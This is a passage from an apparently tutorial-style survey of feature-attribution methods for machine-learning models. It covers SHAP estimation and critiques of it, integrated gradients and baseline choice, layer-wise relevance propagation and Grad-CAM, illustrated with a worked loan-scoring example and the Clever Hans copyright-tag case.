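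Conditional averaging keeps to realistic cases and can reveal associations that independent averaging cannot. For example, an auditor can use a conditional value to see how far a lender's scores track ethnicity even when ethnicity is not an input to the model, because the value can reflect correlated features such as the applicant's district. A non-zero conditional value therefore does not show that the model uses the feature. Independent averaging more faithfully explains how the model computed its score, as long as the model behaves reasonably on the unrealistic feature combinations it creates.

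Conditional averages are also harder to obtain, because they require an estimate of how each group of known features predicts the score. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) makes these estimates by fitting linear models to the black box's predictions. Its fast fitting method completes 65,000 fits within minutes on a single processor core. The estimates can be accurate only to the extent that the relationship between the features and the score is linear.

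### Computing the values

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires v for all 2^M possible groups of M features. Under either kind of averaging, each v is an average of the model's output over many runs.

SHAP values are faster to compute for some models. For a linear formula with independent averaging, they come straight from the coefficients, as *Methods Overview* pointed out. For decision trees, Lundberg and others developed TreeSHAP after the original paper. To find v for a group, one can walk down the tree, following the instance's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, one follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. TreeSHAP tracks all the groups in a single walk, so the work grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, rather than with 2^M. For a forest, it adds up the results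 from the individual trees.

For other models the values have to come from a sample of groups. The simplest way is to draw random orders of entry, record what each feature adds, and average. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee found needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It fits a linear surrogate to the scores of the sampled groups with the weights

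π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, squared errors and no penalty for complexity, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. With ten features, a group of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, while a group of five has about 0.0014, a seventieth as much. LIME favours samples close to the full instance, whereas Kernel SHAP favours nearly empty groups just as strongly. For the empty group and the full one the formula gives an infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the baseline's score and the instance's score exactly.

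With the empty file as baseline, the lender's six intermediate files all get the same weight, and the regression returns coefficients of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. LIME at w = 1 gave the same coefficients because only two of the lender's facts interact. If three or more features interacted at once, the coefficients could differ. The two surrogates still make different errors here. LIME's is off by 0.15 on all eight scores, while Kernel SHAP's is exactly right for four files, including our applicant's, and 0.3 too low for the four with exactly one of the two serious facts.

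Faster estimators rely on regularities in the problem. Pelegrina and colleagues assume that features interact only in small groups. If they interact at most in pairs, thirty features require estimating 465 numbers instead of more than a billion. Shapley values also depend only on the difference between v for a group and v for the features left out of it. Estimators can therefore evaluate each sampled group together with the features left out, which makes the estimates less variable. *Approximate Shapley value estimation* gives an example with six features, in which drawing features 1 and 2 means also evaluating features 3, 4, 5 and 6. Mathematicians call this kind of difference between paired values the odd part of a function, which explains the title of *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026).

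*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) sorts current estimators into three families. Some use every sampled group of features to estimate every feature's Shapley value, some fit a regression as Kernel SHAP does, and hybrids combine the two. RegressionMSR, a hybrid, fits a proxy model to the sampled values and computes the proxy's Shapley values. It then estimates the Shapley values of the proxy's errors and adds them as a correction. A poor proxy therefore makes the estimates less accurate but doesn't make them converge to the wrong values.

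Most of these estimators select the groups to sample in advance. *ShapleyOG* (November 2026) instead chooses new groups based on the values already computed. At equal total running time, including the time spent choosing groups, it had a lower average error than the best non-adaptive estimators when each evaluation of v took a tenth of a second or more and the budget was several thousand evaluations. For models that are much faster to evaluate, the simpler estimators may still be the better choice.

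### The honours student who scores zero

A better estimator gets closer to the exact Shapley values, but those values may themselves be flawed. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, argued this using a decision tree small enough to check by hand. A college uses the tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree first splits on honours status and predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, it predicts 0 if they study humanities or sciences. If they study arts, it predicts 4 when their household is not urban and 7 when it is.

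The instance is an honours student (feature 1) from an urban household (feature 2) who studies sciences (feature 3). Her honours status guarantees a prediction of 1, whatever her household or field. With all twelve possible students equally common, the averages are as follows.

| What we know about her | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 |
| Urban household | 1.67 |
| Sciences | 0.5 |
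| Urban household and sciences | 0.5 |
| Honours, with or without the other facts | 1 |

Learning that she is an honours student lowers the average from 1.42 to 1 if we know nothing else, and from 1.67 to 1 if we know only about her household. It raises the average from 0.5 to 1 if we already know that she studies sciences. Weighted by the Shapley formula, these changes cancel exactly, so feature 1, her honours status, gets 0. It therefore appears to have played no part in the prediction, although it is the only feature that determines it. Feature 2 gets 0.083 and feature 3 gets −0.5.

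Changing the 4 and the 7 to 2 and 3 gives a second tree that makes the same predictions as before for every honours student. The values become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, and honours status now ranks first. The explanation for a science student with honours has changed because the college's predictions for arts students without honours changed.

The effect can be arbitrarily large. In the July 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) presented an example by Olivier Létoffé with two yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1 − 6α or 1 + 2α, depending on the second feature. For the instance (1, 1), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets α, for any nonzero α. The group has also constructed models with smoothly varying outputs that show the same effect, so it doesn't depend on the abrupt jumps of a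 decision tree.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers checked all 65,536 functions that map four yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no decision. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero value for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest value of all. These percentages count a function if the problem occurs for any of its sixteen inputs, which makes the last problem look more common than it is. It occurs in 1,664 of the more than one million pairs of function and input. None of the functions shows the complete reversal found in the student tree, where every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant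 feature gets a non-zero value.

The student example averages the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 7, which makes sense for a count of activities but would be meaningless for a classifier whose labels just happen to be numbers. As a partial remedy, Marques-Silva describes replacing the predicted number with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. For the student, this gives 0.5 to honours status and 0 to both other features. According to Marques-Silva, the remedy removes the problems for classifiers with several labels but not for those with only yes or no as labels.

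Another applicant to the lender has a missed payment but no high debt or new account. This time SHAP explains the decision instead of the score, with 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "grant". The lender refuses three quarters of all files, so the starting point is 0.75. SHAP gives the missed payment 0.375, the absence of high debt −0.125 and the absence of a new account 0. The missed payment alone ensures refusal, so the −0.125 is misleading by the critics' definition. But it has a clear meaning, since the absence of high debt would make refusal less likely for someone whose payment history we didn't know.

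### Corrected scores

The critics fault v rather than Shapley's rule, and *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces v with a function that is 1 if fixing the features in S at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit when adding it turns an insufficient group into a sufficient one. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure the power of voters, who matter when they turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

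| Case | Ordinary SHAP values (average baseline) | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Student: honours, urban, sciences | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Loan, all three marks: payment, debt, account | 0.075, 0.075, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The corrected scores describe the loan decision well, since either serious fact ensures refusal and the new account never does. They don't show that the new account raised the classifier's score by 0.2, because they contain no information about that score.

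Checking that a group of features guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception, which is too slow for complex models. Marques-Silva and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, therefore looks for exceptions only in a sample of inputs. Its scores are rigorous for that sample, but the researchers acknowledge that the scores may not match the model itself.

One comparison of nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software covered ten tables of data, with 50 test cases each, and 20 images of handwritten digits. Both tools used the same samples. The measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the five top-ranked features. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data set and 0.70 on another small problem, but it fell to 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data, 0.05 on insurance data and 0 on the digits. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé,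 Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports the same results and concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which is too strong given the agreement on the two small problems.

The low figures are also hard to interpret because part of the disagreement on images may come from nuSHAP's own approximation. nuSHAP counts a group of pixels as sufficient if no sampled input has the same values for those pixels but a different label. A digit image has 784 pixels, and nuSHAP had about 2,900 sampled inputs to check against, so a large group may match none of them and count as sufficient by default.

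The corrected scores also lose information. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, the same researchers, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), call them coarse because they treat all insufficient groups of features alike. In their example, changing any one feature leaves the prediction the same, but seven inputs that differ from the instance in two features get a different prediction. Fixing any two of the three features guarantees the prediction, so the corrected scores are a third each. But feature 3 differs in six of the seven inputs, feature 1 in five and feature 2 in only three. Their finer score, AxFi, credits a group for each of the seven inputs it rules out, so it divides the credit among features 3, 1 and 2 in the ratio 6:5:3.

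### Two meanings of importance

SHAP can be defended against its critics on the grounds that it divides the difference between a prediction and an average, and was never meant to measure what fixes a decision. The student's prediction is 1 and the average is 1.42, so the values have to sum to −0.42. Most of that reduction comes from her studying sciences, since only arts students get the high predictions. Honours status moves the prediction towards 1 from above or below, which a single signed number can't represent. On this view, the corrected scores measure something different, and disagreement between the two methods is no more a fault in SHAP than in nuSHAP.

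Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipated this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They answer that if a decisive feature can get 0 and a useless one the largest value, they can't see how to interpret the numbers without misleading decision-makers. They also cite the claim by SHAP proponents Štrumbelj and Kononenko that any effect of the features on the output would show up in the contributions, to which the student tree is a counterexample.

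The critics are right that people misread SHAP values. A value of 0 does not mean that a feature was unimportant, and a large value does not mean that the decision depended on the feature. Their examples prove both points. Better estimation would not solve the problem, because the exact value for the honours student is still 0. SHAP is therefore unsuitable for finding out what would keep a refusal in place.

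Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreement with relevance, so their examples don't show that SHAP is wrong about why a score differs from the average. Constructed trees and four-feature functions also don't show how often published conclusions would change. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. This is reasonable where a study treated SHAP values as evidence of what determined individual decisions, and much less pressing where it used them to describe how scores vary around an average.

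## Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

SHAP has to run the model on many groups of features. In a neural network, computing the gradient takes less computation and gives the slope of the score in the direction of every feature at once. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) note in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that a single forward and backward pass is enough. The forward pass computes the score, and the backward pass computes all the slopes together, whether the input has three features or 150,000 colour values. Integrated gradients collects these slopes at many points between a baseline and the instance and adds them up.

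### What a single gradient misses

In a linear formula, each feature's slope is its coefficient, and multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value gives its contribution. Early methods for networks copied this by multiplying each feature's value by its gradient at the instance.

A network's slopes vary from place to place, though, so the slope at the instance may reveal little about how the features produced the score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives the only feature no credit.

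This levelling off, called saturation, happened with the refused applicant, whose gradient was 0, 0 and 0.2. It also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image network as a photograph fades in from a baseline image. The output for the correct label rises while the picture is still faint, then barely changes.

### The path integral

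Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to follow the score all the way up. For an instance x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the instance. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the bracket in front is the distance the feature travels. In practice a sum over m equal steps replaces the integral:

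IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the score a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the instance. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope for feature i. Integrating the slope of h from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), the instance's score minus the baseline's. Integrating the sum feature by feature gives the attributions, so they add up to the same difference. Completeness still holds if the score has a few kinks along the line, like the one in ReLU, because single points contribute nothing to an integral. It fails if the score jumps. Integrated gradients therefore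 cannot explain a yes-or-no decision, which is flat on both sides of its threshold, because its slopes do not reflect the jump between them.

### The loan applicant from three baselines

Applying the method to the lender requires letting each fact take any value from 0 to 1. The line from the empty file to the applicant passes through the points (α, α, α). On this line, x₁ + x₂ equals 2α, which reaches 1 halfway. The slopes for the missed payment and high debt are therefore each 0.6 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, an average of 0.3. The slope for the new account is 0.2 throughout.

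Completeness can be used to check whether there are enough steps. With five steps, only two fall in the first half of the line, so the two serious facts get attributions of 0.24 each. The attributions then sum to 0.68 instead of 0.8, which shows that five steps are too few. With 25 steps, the sum is 0.776.

The result also depends on where the line starts.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Missed payment | High debt | New account | Sum |
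|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half of everything (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each of the eight files in turn, averaged | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

All three rows are complete. With the baseline at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the middle term of the lender's formula is already at its full 0.6, so the whole line lies in the flat region and the serious facts get zero attribution, as they do with the plain gradient. Integrating avoids saturation only if the baseline lies outside the saturated region.

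The first and third rows match the SHAP values for the same baselines, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and instance (1, 3). SHAP switches in one whole feature at a time and gives each feature 0.5. Integrated gradients raises both features together and gives x₁ the entire 1, because x₁ is the smaller all along the path. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". SHAP also needs more computation, since following just one of its orders through a picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network.

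### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by its properties because they could not think of an experiment that would separate failures of the attribution method from other causes. If deleting the top-ranked pixels barely lowers the score, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural image that the deletion created. They began with two requirements. Sensitivity means that if the instance and baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this in the one-feature network above. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Some methods that pass relevance back layer by layer violate this requirement.

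"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) also claimed that only methods that add up slopes along a path satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two other axioms. The first, often called dummy, requires an attribution of zero for any feature the model ignores. The second, linearity, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. The paper argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

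The first claim was wrong as stated. It relied on an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, where costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a network's score can fall as well as rise, which allows paths on which a feature temporarily moves backwards. They repair the theorem by adding an axiom that forbids negative attributions when the score never falls as any feature moves towards the instance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients.

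The repair is mainly of mathematical interest and matters less to the refused applicant. The axioms don't favour an empty file over a half-full one as the baseline, and they don't guarantee stable attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues show that such extreme sensitivity to small input changes can arise in a common class of networks.

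The most convincing of the original applications uncovered a bug in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which had not fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the attributions showed that the word "charles" was a trigger for the yes-or-no type.

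### Choosing a baseline for images

A black image is the usual baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can make the network give it a near-zero score for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, traces of the microscope would appear in the explanation.

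A black baseline gives zero attribution to any pixel that is already black, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. The black parts of a killer whale therefore get no credit, however much the network relies on them. The same problem affects tabular data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk.

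Any single-colour baseline has this blind spot, so the article compares several alternatives. A blurred copy of the picture removes detail but favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Setting each pixel to the extreme value farthest from its own avoids zeros, but the resulting picture contains much information about the original. Random noise has only scattered blind spots, and averaging over many noise images removes most of them. Expected gradients averages over real training images instead, as in the third row of the loan table, but needs more samples to converge.

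The article then tested these baselines on 1,000 pictures by replacing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did best overall, though the article does not pick a best baseline. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test can favour the baseline that resembles how it removes information.

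*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for gradient times input, integrated gradients and expected gradients, an average slope multiplied by a distance from the baseline. The methods differ only in the baseline and in the points over which they average. These choices can reverse a ranking, so in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) want every study to report them alongside its attributions.

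### Choosing a baseline for text

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into an embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline. These match no actual word, but unimportant words tend to get small embeddings during training, so zero is a reasonable way to represent an unimportant word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three other options for the model RoBERTa: the token that marks a hidden word, the token that pads short texts, and the mean of all embeddings.

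The hidden-word token suits models trained to fill in blanks, because it appeared often in their training and they learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, and adds that models trained to predict text one token at a time have no equivalent. Those models process zeros and padding as unusual inputs, not as missing information.

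Most large language models work in this way, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline and found that it gave too much weight to the earliest tokens, which hid the decisive word, "Columbia". It concluded that the method performs poorly for such models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, including the plain gradient and its average over noisy copies of the input. The two findings are compatible, because integrated gradients can be more reliable than simpler gradient methods and still miss the decisive word.

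### Noisy maps

Heat maps from gradients often look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the slope for one pixel swung widely under changes to a picture too small to see, even though the network's label stayed correct. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the maps from about 50 copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. They recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The same averaging works with integrated gradients.

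Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on 200 pictures, and acknowledged that the speckles might reflect what the network really does. Later measurements support that possibility. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared SmoothGrad with integrated gradients on six image networks. On all six, SmoothGrad's smoother maps were more plausible, in that they overlapped better with the object in the picture. But they were less faithful on all six by tests that removed or restored pixels in order of importance, because they were worse at finding the pixels that moved the score.

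Their own method, ERIG, keeps the straight path but changes how each step's credit is divided. At every step it takes the change in the score and shares it among the pixels with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel i. A large τ makes the shares nearly equal, so a sudden spike in one slope has little effect. Across eleven networks, ERIG was about level with the best rival at ranking pixels (0.44% ahead on the ImageNet photographs), about 24% better at locating the object, and about 47 times more stable under small changes to the picture.

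ERIG gains stability but violates the dummy axiom, because exp(0) is 1 and so a feature with no slope still gets a share. Suppose the lender's file also records a new phone number, which the formula ignores. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend for images, the phone number gets 0.19 of the 0.8. That value is too high for such a small model, but no τ brings the share to exactly zero. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation accurate, since a map that gave every pixel the same number would also be perfectly stable.

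### Unrealistic inputs and other paths

The integrated gradients explanation of the loan depends on how the formula treats inputs that cannot occur, such as half a missed payment. Suppose another lender replaces min(1, x₁ + x₂) with x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂². Both formulas give the same scores to all eight possible applicants. But with the empty file as the baseline, integrated gradients now assigns 0.4 to the missed payment and 0.2 to high debt, instead of 0.3 each. SHAP, which uses only the eight real files here, assigns 0.3 to each under either formula. Half-faded photographs and points between two word embeddings raise the same problem, as do LIME's unrealistic samples.

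Many researchers have therefore tried other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) introduces Guided IG, which is meant to reduce the noise that builds up along the straight line. For one picture in the paper, the score barely changed over the last 70% of the line, but the individual slopes stayed large. Completeness constrains only the total, so irrelevant pixels can collect large positive and negative amounts that cancel out. At each step, Guided IG changes only the 10% of pixels with the smallest slopes and leaves the rest for later. The user can keep the path from straying too far by forcing it to touch the straight line at chosen points.

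Blur IG, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), follows a path from a blurred copy of the picture to the sharp original, so it needs no separate baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the picture's main structure before its detail. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the single faded picture with a distribution of inputs and tracks the model's average response as more information about the features comes in. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but averages over baselines sampled along it. Other methods use generative models, which produce realistic pictures, to draw a curved path from random noise to the photograph.

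Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that such methods usually change the baseline and the path together, though the two have different effects. The baseline determines the total to explain, and the path affects only how the part due to interactions between features is divided. For example, the new account gets 0.2 on any path from the empty file to the applicant, and only the split of the 0.6 from the "or" depends on the path.

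To separate the effects, they tested 15 methods on three sets of photographs and two networks. The deletion score in the table is the network's average probability for the correct label as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so a good map gives a low score. Insertion adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a high score.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
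| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Curved path from the better of two generative models | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Straight line, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 random paths from one noise baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 straight lines, each from its own noise baseline | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Straightening the curved paths while keeping their endpoints improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons for one generative model and worsened them in 3. For the other model, it improved results in 10 and worsened them in 13. The generative models also compute a separate noise baseline for each photograph, and shuffling these baselines among the photographs lowered the deletion score in all twelve settings. Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing black with noise, which doesn't require a generative model.

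Guided IG does worse here than in its original paper. Its deletion score is better than that of plain integrated gradients, but its insertion score is lower. Myana and colleagues found that Guided IG had worse deletion scores than plain integrated gradients on all six networks they compared.

The test may have favoured the noise baseline, because it fills deleted pixels with the average colour of the training pictures, and noise centred on mid-grey is closer to that colour than black is. But averaging over 16 noise baselines also improved results on measures that don't fill in pixels. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 85% of the time instead of 71%, and the maps for two different labels of the same picture became less alike. Noise baselines are therefore currently the best-supported repair for images, though averaging over 16 of them takes sixteen times the computation of a single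 line. Kavak and Wachinger did not test ERIG, or the methods that follow curved paths through the compressed codes of a generative model instead of through pictures.

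## Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM: heat maps from inside the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no baseline, whereas integrated gradients runs the network at many points and gives a result that depends on the baseline. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which starts from the score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Grad-CAM, published a year later, goes only part of the way back through the network and gives a coarser map.

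### Dividing the score layer by layer

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function such as ReLU. Its relevance is the part of the score that LRP assigns to it. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ to the total zⱼ of unit j, and unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives input i

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

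If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from each. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevance of 3 and −1 from that unit. The minus sign means the second input counts against the label.

The shares become huge when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they get 30 and −29. The stabilised rule, or ε-rule, prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

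Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here sign(zⱼ) is −1 for a negative total and 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5. They now sum to 0.5 instead of 1 because the stabiliser absorbs the other half.

The αβ-rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately, without losing relevance to a stabiliser. It then weights them by α and β, which sum to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count.

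Every layer's relevance sums to the score, apart from what constants and stabilisers absorb. Bach and colleagues call this conservation and point out that it does not guarantee a sensible explanation. For example, if the score were divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the shares would sum correctly, but they would all have the same sign as the score, so no pixel could count against a label.

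Users therefore have to choose rules, often a different one for each type of layer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers of tissue images, uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final layer and the αβ-rule in earlier ones. In its heat maps, red pixels are evidence for the label and blue pixels are evidence against it.

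### The lender as a network

The lender's formula becomes a small network if we write it as

h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), f = 0.7 − 0.6h + 0.2x₃

The unit h is 1 for a file with neither a missed payment nor high debt, and 0 otherwise. Our applicant has all three marks, so h is 0 and contributes nothing to the score of 0.9. The new account contributes 0.2 and the constant 0.7. Because h has zero relevance, the missed payment and the high debt also receive zero. Bach and colleagues measure scores from the decision threshold, which here means subtracting 0.5 first, but that only lowers the constant's contribution to 0.2.

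One-at-a-time removal failed in the same way, and the two failures are related. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that in networks built from ReLU units, basic LRP gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Bach and colleagues allow the constant's relevance to be spread evenly over a unit's inputs. For the applicant, this makes the shares sum to the full 0.9, but the new account still ranks first.

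DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) avoids the problem by passing back differences from a baseline instead of the values themselves. With the empty file as baseline, the total inside h falls from 1 to −1 and h's output falls from 1 to 0, so each unit of change in the total counts as half a unit of change in the output. The missed payment changes the total by −1, so it accounts for −0.5 of the change in h's output. Multiplying by the weight of −0.6 gives a contribution of 0.3.

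| Method | Missed payment | High debt | New account | Left with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Basic LRP, constants spread over inputs | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.55 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, empty file as baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

DeepLIFT's values satisfy completeness and equal the SHAP values for that baseline. Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a file that already had a missed payment, h would be 0 throughout and high debt would get a value of 0.

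LRP can also violate the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues require. The lender's score can be written as 0.1 + 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.6·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2x₃, which equals the first version for every input. With only positive contributions counted, the αβ-rule assigns the applicant's three facts relevances of 0, 0 and 0.2 in the first network but 0.36, 0.36 and 0.12 in the second.

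### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern occurs at each place. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its maps still record where those things are. Later layers do not keep those locations.

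Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map, Z its number of cells and y the score for the label. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

For example, if a cell has the value 2 in a map with weight 0.5 and the value 3 in a map with weight −0.2, its result is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Grad-CAM sets negative results to 0, because places that lower the score for "cat" probably belong to something else, such as a dog. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

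The heat map is coarse because it has only as many cells as each feature map. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, this is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. The map can locate a cat but can't show whether its stripes led to the label "tiger cat". It also doesn't satisfy completeness, so it doesn't show how much of the score each place accounts for.

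To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient back to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures, but they noticed that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph are nearly identical, so the product relies on Grad-CAM to distinguish the two animals.

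Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects, by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region. The error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since a network may recognise an object by its surroundings. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) calls Grad-CAM the most used tool for explaining convolutional image models, but also a heuristic without solid theoretical backing.

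### Horses and a copyright tag

The best-known discovery made with LRP is that a classifier relied on such surroundings. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that uses statistics of local image patterns. The network was better overall, with an average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two were almost level on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

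The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Those pictures came from the same online archive of horse photographs. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

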